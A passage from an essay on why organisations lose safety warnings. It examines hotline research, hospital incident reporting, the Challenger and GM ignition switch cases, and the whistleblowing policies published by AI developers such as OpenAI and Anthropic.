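In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested hotlines at nearly 250 firms by sending each four inquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. Firms that relied on their hotlines would surely have noticed these faults. But only about 10% of firms failed to respond in good time, so most hotlines are not just for show. In an earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Soltes concluded that critics overstate how often firms disregard allegations.

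A firm may answer hotline calls without properly investigating what callers report. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. The manager wrote that before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the ones the company could have acted on. More than seven calls over two years pointed to a single theft scheme, which cost ADT over $100,000. A proper response to the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

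Hotlines also receive few reports about dangerous products. The Ethics Resource Center (2010) found that only 3% of reports of internal misconduct came through a hotline. Speeki's *What's in that whistleblowing report?* classifies 54.9% of a large sample of such reports as human resources matters, 15.7% as business ethics and 11.8% as misuse of company assets. Ines's report about the hot pack would therefore go to someone who mostly handles human resources complaints.

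Anonymity can make a report less likely to be acted on. The Journal of Accountancy describes research in which members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts, found anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend resources on them. The cheap-talk model roughly predicts this, since an anonymous caller has no track record. NASA's analysts partly avoid the problem because they can phone reporters before removing their names.

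### More reports, fewer lawsuits

In the largest study of hotlines, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed US firms, all customers of the hotline provider NAVEX Global. Welch explains in Security Magazine that NAVEX gave them limited access to records from 2004 to 2017. They saw no names and none of the text that reporters wrote. They measured how actively each firm's employees used its system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with the firm's later legal troubles.

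*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of Stubben and Welch's study. Firms that used their internal reporting systems more by one standard deviation, a sizeable difference, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that firms with busier hotlines had more reports made to regulators.

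A firm can receive many hotline reports without being badly run. If reports simply tracked misconduct, firms with more reports should face more lawsuits. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* says that many executive teams told the researchers they were aiming for zero reports. A firm can reach zero without reducing misconduct if it doesn't tell employees that the hotline exists.

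The study can't show that the hotline prevented the lawsuits. Firms with active systems were also older and more profitable, and among larger firms, those with weak governance used their systems less. A well-run firm may advertise its hotline and also treat customers properly, in which case it would face fewer lawsuits even if it ignored every call. Statistical controls adjust only for differences that researchers measured, and good management is hard to measure. A stronger test would introduce the hotline at different sites on randomly chosen dates.

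A firm could also use early warnings to settle with an angry employee before she sues, without changing whatever made her angry. Fewer lawsuits would then benefit shareholders but provide little evidence about safety. Over half of the reports concerned human resources, so the study gives only weak support to the idea that a hotline would stop a dangerous battery.

### Half the harm in American hospitals

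Hospitals took incident reporting from aviation and nuclear power. The inspector general of the US health department checked how well it works by finding cases of harm independently and then asking hospitals what they knew about them. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events among older and disabled patients on Medicare, and their reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49% of them.

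In 46% of the harm events that hospitals missed, staff had not considered what happened to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. In other cases, recording such an event wasn't standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions of harm. Fear was not the main explanation hospitals gave, and the systems-theoretic account explains these cases well. A nurse who has never learned to count a bad drug reaction as reportable harm may not report it despite being willing to speak up, and a promise of immunity wouldn't change that. But hospitals were answering in 2023 about patients discharged in October 2018, and it is more comfortable for them to say that staff didn't recognize harm than that staff were afraid to report it.

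Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) points out that the inspector general's 2012 figure for missed events was 86%, so hospitals now catch a much larger share. However, HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and that even fewer led to improvements. Of 15 captured events that hospitals had to report to federal or state authorities, they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

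England and Wales went further than the United States in collecting reports centrally. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that the health service's national system, opened in 2003, gathered over 4 million reports, compared with about 1.25 million for the much older ASRS. Yet long-term studies found little evidence that care had become safer. Charles Billings, who led the creation of the ASRS, had anticipated this. *Incident reporting and patient safety* quotes his warning that "too many people thought that incident reporting was the core" of what they needed. They had copied the form and the database but not the analysts, the alerts or the people who respond to them.

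Some researchers think the reports are still worth analysing. *Opportunities for incident reporting* comes from a group that analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practice and similar services, and developed a method for learning from them. The group doesn't want more reports for their own sake. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* summarises a different proposal, which is to build reporting around each hospital's own learning because national and local systems receive more reports than they can handle. This approach seems better suited to problems like a faulty ward routine, while central reporting seems more useful for a faulty pump that hundreds of hospitals own.

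### A case closed and a launch unchanged

Luhmann's theory suggests a more basic objection to separate channels. Suppose Ines calls the battery firm's hotline three weeks before the launch. An outside contractor writes down her concern and forwards it to the legal department. A lawyer checks whether anyone broke a rule and finds that nobody did, because the batch passed on its average temperature. On the ninth day, the lawyer closes the case as "unsubstantiated". The next report to the board includes it among the cases resolved on time, but the launch committee never hears about pack 17.

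Everyone here did their job, and Ines suffered no retaliation. But the people who run the hotline decide how to handle the case, such as whether to open it, whom to assign it to and when to close it. Each decision leads to another about the case, and none affects the launch. The hotline can even make the firm less likely to act on a concern. If Ines raises pack 17 at the launch meeting, the director can now tell her to use the proper channel, which removes her concern from the one meeting where people could act on it.

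The lawyer may have closed the case quickly because nothing rewarded her for looking further, as a defender of the incentives-and-channels account could argue, but a more diligent lawyer would still have been asking whether someone broke a rule. The ASRS is a better counterexample to that account. It has no authority over anyone and sits outside every airline, yet airports repaint markings because its analysts ask what somebody could fix and write to whoever can fix it.

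### Connecting the channel to the decision

A firm can set a deadline for answering reports. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, a European Union directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to have internal reporting channels. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and generally three months to tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do. Three months would be too long for Ines, whose firm launches its battery in three weeks. The deadline for answering a safety concern should depend on the decision the concern affects, so that her firm has to answer her before it ships the battery.

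The firm should also send its answer to the reporter. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* lists a feeling that nothing will improve among the main reasons health staff don't report, and calls feedback essential to keeping them motivated. Feedback also lets reporters correct misunderstandings. If the lawyer had told Ines that nobody broke a rule, Ines could have replied that the rule was the problem. Strict confidentiality makes feedback harder. Once NASA has returned the strip, it no longer knows whom to write to, so it publishes lessons for everyone in a monthly newsletter. A firm can give an anonymous reporter a case number that lets her read and answer messages without revealing her name.

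Access to the board helps if a concern implicates the managers who would otherwise handle it. But a board that receives only totals will learn that staff closed 96% of cases on time and won't learn about pack 17, because uncertainty absorption will again have removed it. Directors would learn more from reading a few original reports each quarter, along with every open concern about a product that is about to launch.

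The strongest feature is the power to stop work. The firm could let any test engineer hold a launch for two days, after which it goes ahead unless the head of engineering extends the hold in writing. The launch would wait, as it did for Tomas's signature, but one anxious engineer couldn't block it indefinitely. In the earlier example of 200 concerns, managers pursued 40 false alarms. If each had held up a launch for two days, the firm would have lost 80 launch days in a year. To limit such delays, the firm might reserve the power for concerns about fire or injury.

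Managers can also test the reporting channel. Soltes suggests that investigators call a company's hotline themselves to see whether it works. A battery firm could go further by submitting a realistic concern about an upcoming launch and checking whether it reaches the launch committee in time. If the concern stops in the legal department, the firm could discover the problem before it contributes to a fire.

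### Where the evidence is strongest

Confidential reporting has the best record where many organisations use the same equipment and procedures. One crew's near miss at Dulles could have warned every other airline that flew there. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, states the underlying premise that many near misses usually come before a serious event and share its causes. A confusing chart fits this pattern, because hundreds of crews will misread it before one of them crashes. A new flaw in a new battery, however, may give no warning before the first fire, or only one overheated pack in testing.

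The people who read reports need to understand the work and have time to review each report, and the reporter needs protection from whoever could punish her. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects reporters from punishment by the FAA, which many pilots fear. A channel that a manager controls offers much less protection to an employee who fears him.

The cost of a repair may matter most, though the evidence on this is thin. NASA's examples are cheap repairs, such as fresh paint or a corrected chart. An airport manager loses almost nothing by agreeing to them, so a polite notice is enough. If the firm delayed the battery, it could miss its summer season. If the battery industry had its own ASRS, a report from Ines might warn other manufacturers about the weak weld, and they might quietly change supplier, but her own firm could still launch on schedule.

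## Challenger and the General Motors ignition switch: the two accounts tested

On 27 January 1986, engineers at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol got further than Ines could have with a hotline. They put their objection to the managers preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, and their own vice-president of engineering recommended a delay. NASA launched anyway, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died. General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, and most of the people there who handled the complaints didn't think they were dealing with a danger. A good account of lost warnings should explain both cases.

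### How burned seals became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) concluded that the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster had failed and let hot gas escape.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of the joint apart, which loosened the seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his own superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

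An O-ring first burned in flight in November 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall didn't enter the damage in its problem-tracking system. After further damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, while a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Officials accepted that margin, less than 6%, as a reason to keep flying. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed, though the backup ring held.

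A safety check was making O-ring damage more common. Technicians tested each joint by forcing air into it, which blew holes in the protective putty that could let jets of hot gas reach the ring. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments. After technicians raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the missions did. Engineers knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure could miss a ring that wasn't sealing.

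The coldest launch before Challenger was in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the main ring in two of the joints between segments. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the hardware, suspected that cold had stiffened the rubber. In a later laboratory test, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds as the gap widened, but at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the backup ring could reliably seal only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

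Thiokol noted in its 18-page analysis of that flight that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it was a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable and left out temperature. This uncertainty absorption happened even though the full analysis existed and Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had asked for a history of the damage.

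After the nozzle ring failed, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar that someone had to address before each flight. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. The officials above Marshall who approved launches didn't know the constraint existed. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problem reports that had been open for more than six months. When the Commission asked engineer Brian Russell why he had asked to close an unsolved problem, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

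### The teleconference

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon, and Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, asked them to prepare a recommendation. He wanted the recommendation to come from engineers, not programme managers.

The Commission heard that two Marshall managers understood the first conference call differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it had only raised questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme one level above Marshall, but Reinartz decided not to.

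On the second call, which began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. Boisjoly said that sealing the joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot, but he had no further data.

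A better graph would have helped him. The managers looked only at flights with damage, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches below 65°F and on three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones (35 of the 10,626 possible sets of four flights).

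This figure makes the evidence look clearer than it was that night. It covers only the joints between segments, which investigators know to examine because one of them failed. Nozzle joints, which it leaves out, had burned on many warm flights. Still, nobody drew the graph that night, although the engineers had the numbers for it.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy said people had taken the remark out of context.

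Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch with a sketch and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching. When the team came back on the line, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

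### A call about the recovery ships

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich. Mulloy warned him that NASA might lose some parachutes because rough seas were driving off the ships that collected the boosters after each flight, but he did not mention the seals.

Mulloy told the Commission that he reported the weather in the recovery area but not the concern about the seals because NASA's launch criteria covered that weather but not the temperature of the joints. He therefore saw the seals as a matter for his own level, which had settled it. In Luhmann's terms, the list of criteria was a decision premise. It led Mulloy to report a threat to the parachutes and gave him no reason to report a possible threat to the crew. The list would also have suited a manager who simply wanted to avoid a delay.

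After the accident, Aldrich, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's head of space flight all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had. He may have been right, but he said so knowing the outcome. On the morning of the launch, another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, did tell Aldrich that it could not assure him that flying was safe with so much ice on the launch pad. NASA engineers had calculated that the ice would miss the shuttle, and Aldrich went ahead. The ice did not cause the accident, but the episode shows that the programme manager could hear a contractor's doubts and still not delay a launch.

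### The case for pressure

One explanation is that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule went ahead despite a danger they knew about. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position and supported the launch at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself instead of passing them on. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah argued for launching before the managers took over.

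The incentives-and-channels account explains that half-hour well. Thiokol's managers depended on NASA for a contract originally worth an estimated $800 million, and NASA's officials had just called their advice appalling. But Mason testified that the criticism made little difference to him. He said the managers had been persuaded by tests showing that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Thiokol also had a commercial reason for caution, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the seals.

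Pressure explains less about the years before. Managers who wanted to hide a danger are unlikely to have imposed a launch constraint on themselves. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall also briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of damage, and still concluded that it was safe to fly. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission's finding as being that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The words in brackets matter because managers who should have known may have made an honest mistake.

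### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research suspecting that managers had knowingly broken rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that doing so had led to the disaster. She explained this with three ideas.

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. Each time a ring burned, engineers investigated, found a reason to tolerate the damage and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next burn was therefore within their experience. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely (0.96²⁴). The safe flights were evidence that the risk was not very high, but they did not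 show that it was low enough for an airline to accept.

Vaughan's "culture of production" was the shared assumption that engineers must always balance safety against cost and schedule. Managers took the schedule seriously without being ordered to, because they already considered it part of good engineering. This makes pressure harder to find in the documents, because people who share the assumption don't experience it as pressure.

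Vaughan used "structural secrecy" to mean that the division of labour can hide information even when nobody is concealing it. Aldrich, for example, told the Commission that Marshall ordered new booster casings in 1985 to test a different joint, but the money came directly from headquarters and bypassed his own office. He said he would have seen that something was wrong if he had controlled that budget. Marshall also did not classify ring damage as an anomaly, so the anomaly reports Aldrich received did not cover it.

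Her account also helps explain how the engineers lost the argument. NASA expected numbers, but Boisjoly's strongest evidence was the colour of grease. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night its managers were trying to prove that the booster would fail. They couldn't, and he didn't notice until days later that the burden of proof had switched. This supports the systems-theoretic account, since what the evidence could show depended on the question people thought they were answering.

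### Objections to Vaughan

The claim that people followed the rules is open to challenge. According to the Commission, NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and Marshall did not report them. Vaughan's defenders can reply that officials followed the rules as their colleagues understood them, but if local habit defines the rules, it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

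Normalisation also explains the years of damage better than it explains the final evening. By then, Thiokol's engineers no longer considered the risk normal. They had recommended against launching below 53°F, and their vice-president had endorsed the recommendation. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power, and the teleconference gives his objection some support. NASA questioned the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers, who had to deal with NASA as a customer, changed it.

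Another difficulty is that the idea fits almost any accident in hindsight. Every complicated machine has oddities that engineers learn to live with, and most never hurt anyone. To show that normalisation makes accidents more likely, researchers would have to compare the oddities that NASA accepted without harm with those that led to accidents. Vaughan studied one technology in depth, so her book is better evidence of how acceptance grows than of how often it ends in disaster.

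Her account is strongest up to the afternoon of 27 January, because it explains why experienced people kept flying the shuttle with seals that burned. After the engineers had opposed the launch, the relationship between the contractor and its customer explains more of what happened.

### A stall that GM called an inconvenience

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several similar cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock it out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, steering and braking became much harder, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. According to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), GM knew of the problem before it put either the Saturn Ion or the Cobalt into production, and had seen it in the Ion by 2001. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014. At the time, it linked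 the switch to at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate the delay. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He found that employees had treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, meaning annoying but not especially serious, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

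Their reasoning made some sense. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) explains that they believed a driver could still steer a stalled car. They didn't realise that the car switched off its airbags when the key left the "run" position. That feature makes sense in a parked car, but it meant that a driver whose engine died at speed lost her airbags just when she was more likely to crash.

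Classifying the stalling as an inconvenience determined what GM did next. US law requires a carmaker to recall a car with a safety defect, whatever the repair costs, but a carmaker can weigh an inconvenience against the cost of fixing it. In 2005 GM engineers closed an inquiry into the switch because none of the possible fixes had an acceptable business case. GM instead told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings, and designed an insert that made the key less likely to turn. Both measures would be reasonable if stalling were only an inconvenience. MPR News quotes Valukas's conclusion that the decision not to call it a safety issue "directly impacted the level of urgency".

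This resembles the earlier case of the clerk who refunded a customer for a smoking battery. Both times, people chose a response to fit the available category before anyone considered the danger. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the inquiry had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. But employees who believed the switch was an inconvenience could reject a repair as too expensive without thinking they were making such a trade.

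### Many committees and no owner

GM had committees that should have caught the mistake. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes one, VAPIR, which brought together engineers working on different parts of the vehicle to notice when a problem in one part affected another. The switch's effect on the airbags was such a problem. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes his finding that "committee after committee" failed to act or acted too slowly.

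Employees had names for what happened at these meetings. In the "GM nod", everyone agreed to a plan and then did nothing. In the "GM salute", which Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* also reports, people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show whose responsibility it was. The nod is token engagement, and it helps explain how a problem could be on many agendas without uptake.

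The problem became harder to trace when Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved a stronger version for later cars without giving it a new part number. Investigators could see that newer Cobalts didn't have the fault, but they couldn't tell why. As Jalopnik notes, they never compared an old switch with a new one. That comparison was eventually made by an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt.

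Some employees had reasons to keep quiet. One told investigators that he hesitated to press safety issues because he believed GM had pushed his predecessor out for doing so. Managers also talked constantly about controlling costs, which discouraged proposals for expensive repairs. A 2008 training presentation told staff to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and to say that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective. The aim was to avoid creating documents that could hurt GM in court, but this wording would also make it harder for an engineer to tell from a colleague's file that the colleague was worried.

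GM's lawyers had clearer warnings. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that some of them did not act on advice that the company could face punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Top officials knew few details about the switch. Safety investigators tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park.

### Was it only incompetence?

Valukas blamed ignorance and delay rather than a cover-up, which favours the systems-theoretic account. But he chaired a law firm that worked for GM, and the company faced possible criminal charges. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that his report amounted to a corporate defence and left out evidence that GM's most senior managers regarded engine stalling as a safety defect.

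The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that carmakers had issued over 300 safety recalls for stalling, and that GM had once lost a court case on the point. If so, GM's engineers were using a category that its lawyers had reason to know was wrong. The group also says that GM had reported to regulators 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled cars. That number is weaker evidence, because people make such claims after crashes of every kind.

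Prosecutors later drew a harsher conclusion than Valukas had. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges, and admitted that it had failed to tell regulators about the defect from the spring of 2012 until early 2014. Ignorance can explain why GM's engineers were slow to connect the stalls with the airbags, but it can't easily explain why the company kept quiet after some employees had made the connection, when a recall would bring lawsuits and bad publicity. As at NASA, decision premises explain most of the long delay, while incentives matter more once people understand the danger.

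### The cases compared

| Stage | Challenger | GM ignition switch |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Engineers saw the joint open in 1977 and the rings burn from 1981. Nobody compared damaged and undamaged flights by temperature. | Engineers and customers noticed the stalls early. For years, staff missed the link to the airbags. |
| Voice | Engineers objected strongly in memos and on the eve of launch. | People complained often about stalling, but few described it as a danger. Some feared pressing safety issues. |
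| Passing upward | An 18-page analysis shrank to one page. The final objection stopped below the programme manager. | Committees and lawyers handled the problem separately. Top officials knew few details. |
| Uptake | Thiokol and Marshall managers made a decision. The officials with the final say never considered the objection. | GM repeatedly made decisions about an inconvenience and did not decide on a recall until 2014. |
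| Remembering | Staff closed the problem report before anyone had fixed the joint. | GM put a stronger switch into new cars under the old part number. |

Fear of speaking does little to explain Challenger, where the engineers said plainly that NASA should not launch. It explains somewhat more at GM, but an engineer who thinks a stall is merely annoying has no safety concern to withhold. Both organisations lost a good deal of information through ordinary summaries and categories. They differed most in how they responded to concerns. Thiokol's managers had to make a decision about a danger and made a bad one, while GM's committees could stay busy for years without having to decide.

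### Which remedy might have worked?

Nobody can rerun either case, so the following are counterfactual judgements.

Better protection for employees would probably not have saved Challenger. Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald all spoke up, and Boisjoly testified that he had made his case and that managers were entitled to decide. Protection might have led somebody to answer when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. At GM it could have helped the employee who feared his predecessor's fate, though he would still have needed to know that the faulty switch could disable the airbags.

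Different incentives would have been more likely to stop the launch. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, so Lund's original recommendation would have been enough if the managers had stuck to it. They might have done so if they had faced no penalty for displeasing NASA. But the shuttle would probably have flown with the same joint on the next warm day. At GM, different incentives would have mattered most after 2012, when many of the cars had already been on the road for years.

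The two cases seem to weaken the argument for adding a new channel for safety concerns. NASA had asked everyone to call Aldrich or his superior with any weather-related objection to the launch, and nobody called about the seals. A direct channel from Thiokol's engineers to Aldrich that bypassed their managers might have worked, although his response to the ice makes this uncertain. GM already received plenty of complaints but needed someone to read the stall reports alongside the airbag reports.

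A different sign-off rule seems the most promising remedy for Challenger. If the launch criteria had included a minimum joint temperature of 53°F, Mulloy would have had to tell Aldrich about the seals when he phoned about the ships. The rule would also have had to bar Marshall from waiving it, since Mulloy had already waived one constraint six times. And somebody would have had to propose the limit earlier, because on the eve of a launch it looked like an excuse for delay.

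Requiring another signature at GM might have achieved little, because VAPIR already gave engineers from different fields a chance to object. GM would have changed more with a rule that treated any stall in a moving car as a safety problem until someone showed otherwise. Engineers could not then have rejected a repair for lack of a business case, and they would have had to find out what else stopped working when the engine did. GM would also have had to investigate many stalls with harmless causes, such as an empty fuel tank.

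## Internal channels and legal protection at AI developers

GM lost years because its staff had classified a danger as an "inconvenience". That mistake should be harder to make at OpenAI because its reporting policy defines an AI safety concern broadly, as any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI (2026) lists examples including gaps in the launch process, weak safeguards against misuse, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. An employee doesn't have to show that anybody broke a law.

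Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, but a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can do something dangerous that is legal. Employees who report such dangers depend largely on their employer's promises for protection.

### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI published its first reporting policy in October 2024, after a public row over exit agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. In the 13-page version from January 2026, OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary discussions of research and launches, because resolving them takes a lot of context. It asks them to escalate concerns that discussion isn't resolving. A later clause allows them to escalate "at any time", for instance if the normal route makes them uncomfortable, but a cautious employee might still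 think they have to try discussion first and delay escalating.

Under the policy, anyone who disagrees with a decision should also consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, disagreement alone doesn't mean something went wrong. This is reasonable, since a firm could hardly function if every outvoted researcher reopened the argument. But Roger Boisjoly took much the same view after the teleconference held the night before the Challenger disaster, when he accepted that the managers were entitled to decide.

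At OpenAI, escalated concerns go to the Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports. OpenAI says it can't use the line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance can send questions to the reporter through the line, and the reporter can answer anonymously.

Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject. Their stated task is to find out whether people with the proper authority and enough knowledge have settled the matter or are settling it. They may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

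OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to ask whether someone with authority has made an informed decision, which is close to asking about uptake. The lawyer who closed Ines's case asked whether anyone had broken a rule. Before the Challenger launch, a reviewer asking OpenAI's question might have discovered that Arnold Aldrich knew nothing about the seals. The question would have been less useful at GM, where committees kept making decisions about the ignition switch, because a reviewer would have had to notice that the committees lacked a crucial fact about the airbags.

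OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. An investigator will also gather documents and interview people. The policy sets no deadlines for safety concerns. A researcher who reports a flawed test three weeks before a launch might get her answer after the launch, and the policy doesn't require anyone to delay the launch while she waits.

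The route can also depend on whether a breach was intentional. An intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, but an accidental one may count only as a safety concern. A researcher who finds that a team skipped a required test may not know whether they forgot it or left it out on purpose.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, which it defines to include isolating, demoting or dismissing someone. This covers some of what the employees in Milliken's interviews feared. However, the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could defend a harsh review by saying that the employee's work had slipped. Between 30 and 45 days after an investigation, Compliance may contact the person who made the report to ask about retaliation, but that clause is part of the misconduct procedure.

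OpenAI's policy lets employees go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and it names several federal regulators, Congress and the California attorney general. It does not give staff the same freedom to talk to journalists. According to an appendix, EU law protects disclosure to the media only in limited circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities failed to act in time. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it added that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

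### What the other developers have published

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, calls the policy partial. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic handles other violations under policies it has not made public.

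Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through a service from NAVEX, the hotline provider whose records Stubben and Welch studied. In the first published version of the policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer, so a report about one executive would go to another. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That could help someone like Ines, who saw one odd reading and didn't know what it meant.

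Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies that outsiders can't read. Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is available to its staff but not to the public. In 2026 it was also developing a separate procedure for AI risks that would send reports to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. xAI has not published a policy.

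In late 2025, the AI news site Transformer reported in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that neither Meta nor Google's parent company had answered its questions about publication. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told the site that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for open policies.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has filled some of the gaps by sending companies a questionnaire. It asked, among other things, whether their policies cover credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. The table combines the answers with the quality scores in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

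| Developer | What outsiders can read | Does the policy cover a danger that breaks no rule? | Quality score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The policy on breaches of its safety framework | Yes, according to the company, though the published policy is narrower | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | A code of conduct | Yes, according to the company | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | The full policy | Yes | 5.4 |
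| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | Yes, according to the company | 4.7 |
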